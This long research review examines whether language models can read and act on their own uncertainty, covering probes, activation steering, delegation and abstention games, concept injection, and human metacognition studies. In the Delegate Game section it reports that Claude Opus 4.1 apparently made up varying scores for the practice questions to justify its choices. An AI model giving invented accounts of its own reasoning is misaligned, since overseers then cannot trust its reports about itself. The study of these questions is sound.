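Pushing the activations towards high surprise raised the output entropy, and pushing them towards low surprise lowered it. The changes were roughly as large as the differences in surprise between the groups. Pushing towards entropy levels from 0 to 0.93 nats had almost no effect, moving the output entropy by only 0.04 nats in chats and 0.06 in web text. The activations therefore contain a readable record of the model's entropy that has little influence on that entropy, a possibility that a probe cannot rule out. The two interventions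 were not quite equal, because G. and Lindsey applied the surprise intervention to 40 layers and the entropy intervention to 17, though they made the entropy push three times as large relative to the distance from the overall average.

They also changed the surprise without touching the activations, by adding a more or less likely token to the same text. If H is the entropy before the token, S its surprise and ΔH the resulting change in entropy, then approximately

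ΔH/H = a(S − H)/H + β.

The surprise S of a token drawn at a temperature of 1 equals the entropy H on average, so S − H measures how much more surprising the token was than expected. The sensitivity a was similar for the base and post-trained models. The constant β was close to zero on web text but strongly negative in chats, so in chats the entropy fell even after a token exactly as surprising as expected.

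This mechanism complicates forecasts at different temperatures. A low temperature favours likely tokens, which make the model's later probabilities more concentrated too. G. and Lindsey saw entropy decline this way over the course of a text even in the base model. The signal reflects the latest input and affects the spread of the next token, so it isn't a forecast of the answer distribution.

### Settled topics and verbal reports

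Post-training also narrows the range of topics a model writes about. G. and Lindsey sampled 50 replies at a temperature of 1 to each of eight open requests, such as to think of a food and explain why it is interesting. For every request, the post-trained model's topics were much more concentrated than the base model's. G. and Lindsey call the spread of topics semantic entropy, a broader use of the term than in the probe studies.

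They interpret the result as the model committing to a topic before it writes the first token. Concentrated replies alone don't prove this, since the model might settle on the food only when it reaches the word. A second experiment supports their interpretation. They began the model's reply with a few words about a particular topic, such as "Haggis is" (a prefill). The rest of the reply had higher entropy when the prompt was the open request about food than when it was a request to describe haggis. The same was true in all eight domains. The effect was reversed in the base model, so the post-trained model seems to have already settled on another topic.

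G. and Lindsey then tested whether the model could report such an interruption. They told it there was a 50% chance that someone else had written the start of its reply, and after it had answered, they asked whether this had happened. In the five domains where short prefills reliably triggered detection, the model gave the verdict "prefilled" a probability of 0.56 to 0.99.

To find the source of the verdict, the researchers replaced the intermediate results that the model had stored while processing the user's request. For example, after a prefill about haggis, they substituted the stored results from a request to describe haggis. Such substitutions lowered the probability of "prefilled" to below 0.01 in four domains and to 0.16 in the fifth. In the opposite test, the model had chosen its own topic. In all eight domains, substituting results from a request about a different topic could make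 it report a prefill that had never happened. The substitution had an effect even when made after the answer was complete, just before the model assessed it.

The verdict did not depend on the surprise signal. When G. and Lindsey kept only the part of the substitution's effect along the directions for entropy and surprise, the verdict did not change. The rest of the effect, on its own, changed the verdict as much as the full substitution did. The verdict and the automatic change in the model's entropy therefore come from different mechanisms, and showing that a signal affects a model's output does not show that the model can report it.

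G. and Lindsey conclude that the model compares its reply with a stored intention. But the substitution changes everything the model has stored about the request, so the model may only be checking whether the reply fits the request. A reader who saw a request about haggis followed by a reply about pizza would also suspect something was wrong. The original detections are harder to explain this way, since haggis is a good answer to a request for any food, though "Haggis is" may seem an abrupt opening. Giving the same texts to another model would show whether the verdicts require access to the first model's intention.

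## Whether models act on their own uncertainty

A probe can find information that a model never uses, and a model can state a plausible confidence without using any internal signal. Language models are trained on many passages in which people say how sure they are, so a model can write "I'm fairly confident" wherever a person would. Decisions are harder to imitate, because sounding confident doesn't help a model that earns points only by answering the questions it would get right and passing on the rest.

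Animals can't describe how sure they are, so psychologists give them tests of varying difficulty and let them decline some. An animal that mostly declines the tests it would have failed may be monitoring its own uncertainty. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) adapted this idea into two games for language models.

### The Delegate Game

In the Delegate Game, a model and a simulated teammate work together to get as many questions right as possible. The prompt begins with 50 practice questions that show how often the teammate is right. For each new question, the model either answers or passes it to the teammate. If the teammate is right 40% of the time, the model should pass whenever its own chance of being right is below 40%.

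Ackerman tested 17 models released between February 2024 and August 2025 on questions from GPQA and SimpleQA, each in a multiple-choice and a short-answer version. Before the game, every model answered the questions in an ordinary test. For models that return token probabilities, Ackerman calculated the entropy over the four answer letters, which is the exact entropy of the answer distribution.

A model that passes on high-entropy questions may be using its uncertainty, or it may be passing on questions that look hard. Ackerman separates the two with partial correlation. This removes from the entropy whatever apparent difficulty can predict, does the same for the decision to pass, and correlates what is left. With a single measure of difficulty d, the partial correlation between entropy e and passing p is

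r(e, p | d) = [r(e, p) − r(e, d) r(p, d)] / √([1 − r(e, d)²][1 − r(p, d)²]).

Suppose that entropy and passing correlate at 0.4, but difficulty correlates with entropy at 0.5 and with passing at 0.6. Controlling for difficulty reduces the correlation between entropy and passing to 0.14, so most of the original relationship came from difficulty.

Ackerman controlled for the question's subject, length, proportion of non-alphabetic characters, and either its human difficulty rating or the type of answer it asks for. The analysis also controlled for the model's own guess at how many college-educated people would know the answer. With these controls, the partial correlation between entropy and passing reached nearly 0.5 for the best model, so entropy accounted for about a quarter of the variation in its decisions that the controls left unexplained. Most of the models that return probabilities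 showed a significant relationship on both multiple-choice sets. Models in reasoning mode did worse, but they gave nearly all the probability to one letter, which left little variation in entropy to correlate with passing.

When Ackerman replaced entropy with whether the earlier answer was correct, the partial correlation never exceeded 0.3, and few models showed an effect on all four question sets. Correctness is a cruder measure of a model's uncertainty, because a model can guess right or be confidently wrong.

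The models also followed misleading cues. Several chose to pass more often on questions with numerical answers, even though they answered those questions more accurately than average. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet made its team more accurate than the better member alone, by 5.4 percentage points on GPQA and 8.6 on SimpleQA.

The decisions were still more informative than the models' reports. When Ackerman asked the models to rate their confidence, their ratings followed surface cues more closely than the decisions did and, in most cases, followed entropy less closely. The models' explanations were worse. Claude Opus 4.1 variously gave its score on the 50 practice questions as 11, 18 or 32, and seems to have made these scores up to fit its decisions.

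### What the difficulty control can miss

A partial correlation removes the effect of difficulty only as far as the controls measure it. Suppose that a question's true difficulty correlates with entropy at 0.5 and with passing at 0.6, and that entropy and passing are otherwise unrelated. Controlling for a perfect measure of difficulty would bring their partial correlation to 0. Controlling for a measure that correlates with true difficulty at 0.7 would leave it at about 0.18, even though the model used only difficulty. Ackerman's controls describe how a question looks and how hard people find it, but a question may be hard for language models for other reasons. Another model's entropy on the same questions would be a stronger control.

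In later conference slides, Ackerman (2026) adds that models might have learned facts about their own abilities during post-training. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) likewise cautions that behavioural tests in general can't rule out spurious correlations in the training data. A survey, *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026), still treats the question as open.

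The game's format creates a different problem. The model replies with one token, either an answer letter or T for the teammate. When no letter has a high probability, T can be the most likely token even if no process in the model monitors uncertainty. Ackerman therefore ran a version in which the model first decides only whether to answer, and sees the question again if it chooses to answer. The effect became smaller but generally remained in the models tested, all of which had shown it in the original game.

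### The Second Chance Game

In the Second Chance Game, a model is told that its earlier answer to a question was wrong and must give a different answer without seeing the earlier one. To avoid repeating it, the model has to work out what it would have said.

Any change of prompt can change some answers, so Ackerman also ran a neutral version, which said that the response had been lost in transmission and asked the model to choose again. If g is the share of answers that change in the game and n the share that change under the neutral prompt, the score is

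(g − n) / (1 − n).

A model that changes 10% of its answers under the neutral prompt and 40% in the game scores 0.33, and one that always changes its answer in the game scores 1. In the multiple-choice analysis, 9 of 12 model versions on GPQA and 10 of 12 on SimpleQA changed significantly more answers in the game than under the neutral prompt. Even the best versions made only about half the changes they should have.

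Ackerman checked whether the models could have done this without predicting their earlier answers. A model that picked at random would do no better than chance on questions it had previously got wrong, but nearly all the models did better. A model that picked implausible options would rarely select its original second choice. A model that added noise to its decision would have higher entropy in the game than in the ordinary test. *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, an interim report on the project, gives figures for the last two checks. Picking at random from the three remaining options would select the second choice 33% of the time.

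| Model | Changed answers that went to the second choice, GPQA | The same, SimpleQA | Change in entropy, GPQA | The same, SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 56.7% | 70.8% | −0.39 | −0.20 |
| GPT-4o | 43.5% | 73.1% | −0.16 | −0.07 |
| Grok 3 | 71.1% | 60.5% | +0.10 | +0.18 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 60.9% | 60.6% | +0.19 | +0.30 |

Only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini changed more answers and passed every check on both question sets. Ackerman concludes that none of the alternative strategies explains these three models' results.

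One finding fits poorly with self-prediction. A model that gives one option nearly all the probability should easily predict its answer and avoid it, while a model that is torn between options should sometimes repeat itself by accident. Ackerman found the reverse, with more changes on questions where the model had been uncertain. (The interim report had given the opposite sign, so this result may be less secure than the others.)

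A simpler process would produce this pattern. Suppose that reading "your answer was incorrect" cuts the leading option's score to a third. An option at 0.60 falls to 0.20, below a second choice at 0.30, so the answer changes. An option at 0.95 falls to 0.32, which is still above a second choice at 0.03, so the answer stays the same. The model would switch to its second choice, mostly on uncertain questions, and the entropy need not rise. The network would have to represent which option was in the lead, but it would not need to predict its answer and then deliberately avoid it. A disturbance that shifted all the scores a little would also flip the closest decisions, even if the network did not represent which option was in the lead.

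Grok 3's behavior shows that naming an answer and avoiding it are different abilities. While passing short-answer questions to its teammate, it sometimes added what it would have said. This often matched its earlier answer, but producing it only required answering the question. When told that those earlier answers were wrong, Grok 3 changed them no more often than under the neutral prompt.

Success in this game would reveal little about whether a model can predict how spread out its answers are, because the model only needs to know its most likely answer, not whether that answer has a probability of 0.4 or 0.9.

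### Confidence and the choice to abstain

In the games, decisions correlated with uncertainty, but this doesn't show that uncertainty caused them. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) tested for a causal link in four phases, using 1,000 SimpleQA questions with four options each.

In Phase 1, the model had to choose one of the four options. Kumaran and colleagues rescaled the probability of the chosen option to match accuracy on a separate set of questions, and they call the result calibrated confidence. They also showed the model its answer in a new prompt and asked it to rate its confidence in words, from "No chance" to "Almost certain".

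In Phase 2, the model could abstain by choosing option 5. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions, and its accuracy on the rest was 69.1%, up from 63.7% when it had to answer every question. Its calibrated confidence from Phase 1 predicted when it would abstain. Each 10-percentage-point increase in confidence lowered the chance of abstaining by about 12 percentage points. This effect was roughly ten times as large as that of question difficulty, question wording or the availability of relevant Wikipedia articles.

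In Phase 4, the prompt instructed the model to abstain if its confidence was below a stated threshold, which ranged from 0% to 100%. The table shows the confidence at which each model was equally likely to answer or abstain in Phase 2. The last column shows the Phase 4 threshold at which a model with a calibrated confidence of 80% was equally likely to answer or abstain. A model that followed the instruction exactly would switch from answering to abstaining at a threshold of 80%.

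| Model | Abstained in Phase 2 | Confidence at the switching point, Phase 2 | Threshold at the switching point, Phase 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56.6% | 77% | 46% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 27.2% | 38% | 54% |
| DeepSeek 671B | 82.0% | 74% | 76% |
| Qwen 80B | 43.8% | 68% | 67% |

All four models abstained more often as the threshold rose and less often when their Phase 1 confidence was high, but only DeepSeek switched between answering and abstaining near the right point. Gemma hardly responded to the original instructions, so Kumaran and colleagues tried twenty paraphrases and used the one that made it abstain on every question at the 100% threshold. Gemma's results therefore show what it can do with a favourable prompt.

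### Changing the activations

Phase 3 provides the causal evidence. Kumaran and colleagues took 25 questions on which Gemma strongly favored an answer over abstaining and 25 on which it favored one only slightly. Gemma had answered all 50 correctly, so the two groups differed in confidence but not in accuracy. They subtracted the average activations of the low-confidence group from those of the high-confidence group to get a direction from low to high confidence. They then shifted Gemma's activations along this direction while it processed 500 new questions.

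Without any push, Gemma abstained on about 28% of the questions. The strongest push towards low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and the strongest push towards high confidence lowered it to 7.0%. Accuracy on the questions it answered was 59.2% with the strongest low-confidence push and 53.7% with the strongest high-confidence push, because the latter made it answer more questions it was likely to get wrong. This direction clearly influences behaviour, unlike the record of entropy that G. and Lindsey studied.

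It's less clear that the direction represents confidence. Kumaran and colleagues chose the two groups by the gap between the best answer's probability and the probability of abstaining. The average probability of abstaining was 0.12 in one group and 0.27 in the other, so the direction may partly encode a tendency to choose option 5, regardless of the reason. Pushing along it would then almost inevitably change how often the model abstains. They argue that the direction should come from the setting where it will be used, but a direction built from Phase 1, where option 5 did not exist, would be a cleaner test.

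Their analysis of the mechanism has the same weakness. They attribute 67% of the effect to a shift of confidence from abstaining to the real answers, and 26% to a change in the rule that turns confidence into a decision. But the first figure includes the probability of option 5, and Gemma abstains exactly when that probability is highest. Much of the 67% may therefore restate the outcome rather than explain it.

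### Which kind of uncertainty

A model that abstains when it is unsure could be responding to the probability of its chosen answer, its chance of being correct or the spread of its answers. These are usually correlated, so an experiment to separate them needs questions on which one changes while another stays about the same. Suppose a model gives four options probabilities of 0.60, 0.39, 0.005 and 0.005 on one question, and 0.62, 0.127, 0.127 and 0.127 on another. The top option has almost the same probability on both questions, but the entropy is 0.73 nats on the first and 1.08 nats on the second.

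In the Delegate Game, the best strategy depends only on the chance of being correct, so the spread is useful only as a clue to that chance. Ackerman used entropy as the predictor but did not compare it with the probability of the leading answer. The partial correlation of almost 0.5 therefore doesn't show that models respond to the spread in particular.

Calibrated confidence depends on the probabilities of the other options as well as the leading one, because it rescales them all with a fitted temperature, which was 4.1 for GPT-4o. At a temperature of 4, the leading option falls from 0.60 to 0.40 on the first question and from 0.62 to 0.33 on the second, because the low-ranked options gain probability. This reverses the order of the two questions, although Kumaran and colleagues state that rescaling preserves it. Calibrated confidence predicted abstention better than raw probability in all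 four models. The researchers interpret this as a better readout of the model's internal confidence, but part of the improvement could come from information about the other options.

Kumaran and colleagues provide better evidence on correctness. Their difficulty score is the share of twenty GPT-4o runs, with the options shuffled each time, that gave the right answer, so it estimates GPT-4o's average chance of being correct. Once they included calibrated confidence, the score barely helped to predict when GPT-4o would abstain. In Gemma, a probe trained to predict correctness also added nothing to the two confidence measures, with an AUROC of 0.51 for abstention. The decision to abstain therefore seems to depend on how strongly the model favours an answer at that moment, whether or not the answer is right.

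The spread of answers doesn't fully explain the decision to abstain either. Gemma's activations just before it answered in Phase 1 predicted whether it would abstain in Phase 2. The AUROC was still 0.75 after Kumaran and colleagues controlled for both confidence measures, the probabilities of all four options, the gap between the top two, and the entropy. They leave open what extra information the activations contain.

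The Phase 2 prompt included a warning that some questions might have no correct option and an instruction to choose 5 if no answer seemed clearly correct. A model's entropy may be as high when it is split between two good options as when it slightly prefers one of four poor ones, but it has a better reason to abstain in the second case, because in the first there is some reason to think that one of the two good options is right. Activations that register how well the options fit the question could separate these cases when the probabilities do not.

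A game that tests whether a model acts on the spread of its own answers would need a different reward. Before answering, the model could bet that two fresh answers to the same question will agree. Its chance of winning would be the sum of the squared probabilities of its possible answers, regardless of which answer is correct. A model that always names Lyon as the capital of France should take this bet every time, even though it should pass the same question to a competent teammate.

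## Internal access or a learned correlate

Many of the forecasts in the earlier sections beat guessing, and a few came close to the results of real sampling. But each experiment leaves open at least one explanation that does not require the model to have access to its own uncertainty. The table compares the main cases. All involve explicit forecasts except the last two, in which researchers studied a decision that should depend on uncertainty.

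| Study | What it forecast | How | Control | Rival explanation that survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kadavath and colleagues | Share of answers that are correct | Trained output | Same training, starting from another model | Difficulty, and the subjects the model is good at |
| Ni and colleagues | Share of answers that agree with the greedy answer | Trained output | Twenty real samples | Features of the question that any model could learn |
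| Binder and colleagues | A letter, word or choice in the response | Trained replies | Another model trained on the same behaviour | The outsider knew too little |
| Karvonen and colleagues | Whether an edit changes how often a behaviour occurs | Trained replies | Another model trained on as many claims | General habits, which the outsider learned equally well |
| Song, Mahowald and Hu | Preference between two sentences or words | Untrained replies | Probabilities of near-identical models | Knowledge of language from shared training |
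| Kirchhof and colleagues | All the likely answers | Written summary | Greedy answer, and a summary of real samples | The model described what might be true, not what it would say |
| *Me, Myself, and π* | Probabilities stated after reasoning | Prompted forecast | Direct answer, and forecasts by untrained outsiders | A more careful or more hedged answer |
| Kossen and colleagues | High or low semantic entropy | Linear probe | Probes trained on correctness | Topic, form and difficulty of the question |
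| Piskorz and colleagues | Range of the predicted numbers | Probe network | Simple rules based on the series | Visible variability of the series |
| Ackerman | Own chance of being right | Decision to pass | Measures of apparent difficulty | Difficulty that those measures miss |
| Kumaran and colleagues | Own confidence | Decision to abstain | Pushes on the activations | A tendency to choose the option for abstaining |

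### Four conditions

The argument for access starts from an accurate forecast. A model, it goes, could hardly forecast its answer distribution accurately unless the forecast drew on the states that produce its answers, so an accurate forecast shows that the model has access to those states. The weak point is the claim that nothing else could make the forecast accurate, because a learned correlate can do so too. Four conditions would make the argument stronger:

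1. Fit: the forecast follows the answer distribution from question to question, not only on average.
2. Outsider: an informed outsider forecasts the same model less well.
3. Change: when the model's answer distribution changes and the question does not, the forecast changes to match.
4. Cause: the forecast depends causally on the states that produce the answers.

### Fit on individual questions

Suppose two models, M and N, each answer the same four questions many times. The table shows how often each model gives its most common answer to each question.

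| Question | M's top-answer share | N's top-answer share | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.625 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 0.35 | 0.90 | 0.625 |

A forecaster who knows how hard each question is for models in general, but nothing about M in particular, might use the average as a forecast of M's share. M's shares differ from their mean of 0.65 by 0.30, 0.25, −0.25 and −0.30. The forecasts have the same mean and differ from it by 0.30, −0.025, −0.25 and −0.025. The correlation is the sum of the products of these differences, divided by the square root of the product of their sums of squares:

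r = 0.154 / √(0.305 × 0.154) ≈ 0.71.

The forecasts are perfectly calibrated in bands, but they are the same for questions on which M behaves very differently. Questions two and four both have a forecast of 0.625, which is exactly M's average share across the two, but M gives its top answer nine times in ten on question two and about one time in three on question four. The forecasts also correlate at 0.71 with N's shares, although M's shares and N's are almost unrelated (r ≈ 0.01).

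Scoring the forecasts only on questions where the two models differ reveals the problem. On questions two and four, the average does no better than chance at picking the one on which M is more consistent. A forecast of 0.80 for question two and 0.50 for question four would get both numbers wrong but rank the questions correctly, so it would contain some information about M that the average lacks.

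A model with real access might still fail this test, because the measured shares contain sampling error and the model may be bad at turning an internal signal into a number. The model Cacioli trained, for example, wrote almost nothing but 5% and 95%. Both problems are manageable if the condition concerns order rather than exact values. With ten replies per question, the standard errors of M's shares on questions two and four are about 0.09 and 0.15, so the true difference of 0.55 is about three times its standard error. Telling a share of 0.90 from one of 0.85 with reasonable confidence would take about 350 replies to each question. Experiments should therefore concentrate on questions where the two models differ widely.

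### Comparison with an informed outsider

A good fit rules out the general difficulty of the questions as the explanation, but the predictions could still come from knowledge of M's habits, such as doing well on sport and badly on opera. An informed outsider therefore needs the same question, a record of M's behaviour on other questions, and to be capable enough to learn from that record.

No experimenter can try every possible outsider, so M's advantage over one of them may only show that the outsider had too little information. Researchers cannot fully rule this out, but they can make it less likely by giving the outsider more examples until it stops improving, and by trying several outsiders. In *Looking Inward*, the outsider did no better with 30,000 examples than with 10,000. Even then, the result shows only that M's forecast contains something that these outsiders could not get from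 this much evidence.

Conversely, a tie does not prove that M has no access, because a near-identical model will almost match M whatever M's forecast is based on. Psychologists have argued over the same inference in people. In 1977, Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often cannot observe what causes their own judgements. They compared what people said had influenced a judgement with the guesses of observers who had only read a description of the situation. The answers were similar and often wrong, which suggested that both groups relied on the same common ideas about what influences people.

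*Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) objects that this use of similarity between observers and participants confounds the test. Two people can give the same answer, one by remembering and the other by guessing well. The wrong answers in Nisbett and Wilson's experiments are therefore stronger evidence than the similarity. If both groups had been right, their agreement would not have shown how the participants knew. The solution, as with M and N, is to look for cases in which private information and public evidence point to different answers.

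### Changing the distribution but not the question

Researchers could alter M so that its shares on questions two and four swap, to 0.35 and 0.90. If M's forecasts depend on its current tendencies, its forecasts for those questions should swap too. A forecast that averages M's original shares with N's would stay the same, because it comes from a fixed record. Its correlation with M's shares would also stay at 0.71, because it is as inaccurate for the altered M as for the original. Steady accuracy after a change therefore doesn't show that a forecast has followed the change. Researchers have to check whether the forecasts changed on the questions where the shares did.

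The change must also take place inside the network. A change of temperature wouldn't do, because the model can't detect it before it writes.

GPT-4o's predictions partly followed its new behaviour after further training, but this can happen without introspection. The essay *Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs* compares it to predicting the lines of a fictional character. A model can use one description of Spider-Man to write both dialogue in which he says he values justice and scenes in which he chooses justly. Similarly, training a model to make risky choices may change a single internal description, such as "the assistant likes risks", which then leads the model both to make those choices and to describe itself as a risk-taker.

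To keep M from relying on a general description of itself, researchers can make changes that no short description covers. For example, they could pick a hundred pairs of questions at random and swap M's shares within each pair. Knowing that it "likes risks" or "is bad at opera" would not help M forecast the result. An outsider who had seen the training examples could memorize the swaps, though, so the change should ideally come from a direct edit to the weights or activations that leaves no trace in text. If M's forecasts still matched its new answers, M would have to be using information that differed from question to question and changed along with the answers. The same internal state might produce both the forecasts and the answers, but that would satisfy the causal condition, because the forecasts would depend on a state that produces the answers.

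### Dependence on the states that produce the answers

The usual way to test whether a model's report depends causally on an internal state is to change the state and see whether the report changes. Lindsey (2026) did this using concept injection in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. He recorded a model's activations as it processed a request to talk about a word, subtracted its average activations for many other words, and added the difference to its activations during a new conversation. The prompt told the model that a researcher might inject "thoughts" and asked whether it detected one. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected the injection and named the concept about 20% of the time. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the publicly released models falsely reported one.

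A forecast of dispersion would need a similar test. Researchers could alter M's activations until its top-answer share on question two fell from 0.90 to 0.60, then check whether its forecast of that share also fell.

A report can depend on a state without being a reliable description of it. In Lindsey's example, a model is asked what it is thinking about while an experimenter stimulates neurons that make it say "love". The model may begin with the usual "I am thinking about" and then complete the sentence with "love" because of the stimulation. The stimulation caused the report, and the report is true, but the model did not recognize its own state before it finished the sentence.

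Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, found a related gap when they repeated the injection experiment with 821 concepts in two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Qwen claimed to detect an injection in up to 54% of coherent replies, depending on the layer, but named the right concept in at most 14% at any layer. About three quarters of its wrong guesses were "apple", so the injected concept evidently had little influence on them.

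Lederman and Mahowald tested whether detection and naming can vary separately by making the model appear to have said the injected word earlier in the conversation. At every layer, this raised the rate of correct naming more than the rate of detection. Correct naming also fell sharply when they stopped the injection before the model began to reply. They conclude that the models detect that something is unusual without identifying what it is, and name the concept mainly because the continuing injection makes them more likely to mention it.

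A signal of uncertainty could be equally uninformative. A model might detect that a question is unusual and say that it is unsure, without any information on whether it would split its answers evenly between two cities or scatter them over ten. An injection can also make a model more likely to say yes. At many layers, Qwen was as likely to report an injection in another model as in itself. Even at a layer and injection strength where this did not happen, it said 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands.

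If the dependence is causal, a push that lowers M's share from 0.90 to 0.60 should therefore lower M's forecast for itself by about 0.30. An equally strong push that doesn't change M's answers shouldn't change its forecast for itself. Neither push should change M's forecast for N. If the first push lowered that forecast too, it would only have made M more likely to predict varied answers in general.

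### Three imagined forecasters

Three imagined forecasters help show what the conditions establish. The first looks up each question in a table of difficulty and reports the average share for M and N. The second is an exact copy of M running on a different computer, and someone asks it how M will answer. The third is M itself, which computes its answer internally and reports the result. Suppose the copy and M can both forecast M's shares correctly.

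| Condition | Difficulty table | Exact copy of M | Silent computation by M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fit | Fails on questions two and four | Met | Met |
| Outsider does worse | Fails, since anyone could use the table | Met against outsiders without M's weights | Met against outsiders without M's weights |
| Forecast changes with M | Fails | Met only if someone updates the copy | Met |
| Forecast depends on the states behind the answers | Fails | Depends on identical weights, but not on M's own run | Met |

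The difficulty table is a pure learned correlate. A more detailed table that recorded M's past answers to these exact questions would fit perfectly, so fit alone can't distinguish such a table from internal access. But an outsider with the same record would predict M's answers equally well, and the table would be out of date as soon as M changed.

The copy does the same computation as M on the same text, so M has no advantage over it. This doesn't show that M lacks privileged access, because the copy has M's weights, not just a record of M's behaviour. A fair test therefore can't count the copy as an outsider. If researchers swap M's shares on questions two and four but leave the copy unchanged, its forecasts will correlate with M's new shares at 0.01, far below the crude difficulty table's 0.71.

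Yet in most self-prediction experiments, the model is in the same position as a copy of itself. Researchers ask for the forecast in one conversation and sample the answers in others, so the forecasting run shares only its weights and parts of the prompt with the runs that produce the answers. Changing the activations only in the forecasting run may change the forecast without changing the answers. To test causal dependence across conversations, researchers have to change the weights or make the same change to the activations in all the runs. Such an experiment can only establish access to tendencies that M shares with every copy of itself. To test for access to the states of one particular run, researchers would have to ask for the forecast in the same conversation.

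The silent model meets all four conditions only if it computes more than a single answer. A model that silently arrives at "Paris" has the equivalent of one reply, so it can report that answer but not whether it would give it 95% or 40% of the time. To predict that percentage, it must also represent how strong the other candidate answers are and convert this into a number.

### Self-modelling and introspection

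People disagree about whether this silent computation is access or just another way of answering the question. The case for access is that the forecast contains information that an outsider with the same text and record lacks, changes when the model changes, and depends on the computation that would produce the answer. It's also hard to see what else a model could do with a new question. People seem to do much the same. Someone asked which of two films they would choose may think about the films and see which one appeals, without recalling their tastes.

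The essay on scepticism answers with an example. Suppose someone asks whether you would say yes or no if asked whether Abraham Lincoln was the 14th president of the United States. You only have to consider whether he was, without examining your own beliefs. The essay suggests that a language model may likewise have worked out the relevant fact before it reaches the question about itself, in which case its report about itself would draw only on information about Lincoln.

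Lindsey draws a similar line, with four criteria for introspective awareness. The model's description of its state must be accurate. It must also be grounded, meaning that it would change if the state were different. The state must influence the description internally, without the model inferring the state from its own output. Finally, the description must come from a metacognitive representation, in which the model registers the state as its own before or while reporting it. Silent computation can satisfy the first three criteria without the fourth, because the model may turn the state directly into words.

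Lindsey prefers terms such as "self-modelling" or "self-simulation" for predictions of the form "in this situation, I would respond in that way", and he would reserve "introspection" for access to internal states. In his view, a model predicts itself better than other models do because it has privileged access to the abstractions it has learned, but this does not show that it is aware of its own processing. He also acknowledges that his injection experiments offer only indirect evidence of metacognitive representations.

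A model can also represent something about itself without using the states in question. Lindsey cites a case study in which the mechanism that detected whether a person or thing was familiar seemed to work separately from the mechanisms that retrieved facts about it. Suppose a name is familiar but the model can't retrieve the date someone asks for. The familiarity mechanism would signal knowledge even though the sampled dates varied widely. This signal would be internal, and perhaps unavailable to any outsider, but it would be a learned correlate of dispersion rather than a case of access, because it doesn't depend on the states that produce the dates.

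Forecasting a distribution is harder for the sceptic to explain than the question about Lincoln. A model asked how often it will answer "Paris" might substitute the probability that Paris is the capital of France, but no fact about the world gives the share of replies in which it will say "cat" when asked for an animal. To write "60%", it would have to represent how strongly it favours "cat" over other animals. Such a forecast comes closer to Lindsey's fourth criterion than naming the animal does. The models trained by Binder and colleagues never stated a share in a reply, although the probabilities in their output matched the shares.

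If access means having information that an informed outsider lacks, a model has access when it silently computes its output distribution and reports the result. Whether it is also introspecting depends on whether a representation of its own state lies between the computation and the report. Accurate forecasts can't show whether that representation exists, no matter how many questions they cover.

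### Direct access and cues in human memory

Psychologists have long debated how people can know that they know something they can't recall. *Memory and the feeling-of-knowing experience* (Hart, 1965) reported two experiments, with 22 and 16 participants. When people failed to recall an item, their feeling of knowing it predicted fairly accurately whether they would recognize it later. Hart took this as evidence of a process that monitors what is in memory. Koriat (1995) calls this the trace-access view and quotes Hart's later description of the feeling as a "storage state indicator".

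Koriat (1993), in *How Do We Know That We Know?*, proposes that people judge whether they know an answer by trying to retrieve it and seeing what comes to mind. Even a failed attempt turns up fragments, such as a first letter or a related name, and the feeling of knowing depends on how many there are and how easily they come. Koriat suggests that people asked only for a judgement run a "mini-simulation" of the search. He contrasts this account with Hart's monitor, which he compares to the directory on a computer disk, since a directory shows whether a file exists without opening it.

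The two accounts predict different mistakes. An independent monitor should still detect the right answer when wrong ones come to mind. If the feeling comes from fragments, many wrong fragments should make people confident that they know something they don't. Koriat's later review of this work, *The Self-Consistency Model of Subjective Confidence* (2012), reports that the number of fragments, right or wrong, predicted later recognition as accurately as people's own feelings did. The feelings are usually accurate because most fragments that come to mind are right, so a monitor isn't needed to explain their accuracy.

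Koriat denies that people have privileged access to such a monitor, but an observer can't see the fragments that come to someone's mind, such as a first letter. A judgement can therefore be an inference from cues and still contain information that outsiders lack. Similarly, showing that a language model's forecast relies on cues would not settle whether the model has internal access. Researchers would have to find out whether the cues come from the question or from the process of answering it.

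The self-consistency model extends this idea to confidence in a choice between two answers. In this model, a person thinks of several considerations, chooses the answer that most of them support, and feels more confident the more they agree. Suppose that 70% of all the considerations a person could think of favour answer A, and that seven come to mind each time. A majority of the seven will then favour A about 87% of the time, so the same person may choose the other answer on another day. According to Koriat, people's confidence reflects how likely they are to choose the same answer again, although they think they are judging whether it is correct.

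He tested this by measuring answer distributions in people. Three students matched 84 pairs of foreign words with their English equivalents on 20 occasions, one a day where possible, and rated their confidence each time. Across the items, average confidence correlated with how often the student chose her usual answer, at 0.50, 0.44 and 0.79 for the three students. Confidence on the first occasion also predicted how often she would repeat that answer on the other 19. In a larger study, 41 people answered each general-knowledge question twice. They repeated 95% of the answers in which they had been more confident than usual and 74% of the others.

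These are forecasts of dispersion from a single attempt, but they don't show that a person knows more about their own consistency than an outsider would. Koriat assumes that people draw their considerations from a largely shared pool, and the data fit this. In the general-knowledge study, when a person later repeated an answer, an average of 60% of the other participants had also given it, compared with 50% when the person later changed it. Someone who knew only how other people had answered could therefore partly predict each person's consistency. Koriat did not compare a person's confidence with such an outsider's forecast.

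Confidence also followed agreement when most people were wrong. People were more confident in right answers than in wrong ones on questions that most people got right, but more confident in wrong answers on questions that most people got wrong.

The comparison with people is limited. In Koriat's model, a person's answers vary because different considerations come to mind on different days, whereas a language model's answers vary only because the software draws tokens at random. The language model therefore has no random sample of considerations to inspect before it writes, although several internal signals could still agree or conflict.

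### Whether there is anything to read off

All of this assumes that dispersion is something inside the model that it could access. On another view, dispersion is a disposition, like the fragility of a glass. A fragile glass would probably break if someone dropped it, but no part of the glass corresponds to the number of drops in ten it would survive. Similarly, an answer distribution describes what would happen if someone sampled the model many times at a given temperature, and the model may contain no quantity that corresponds to it.

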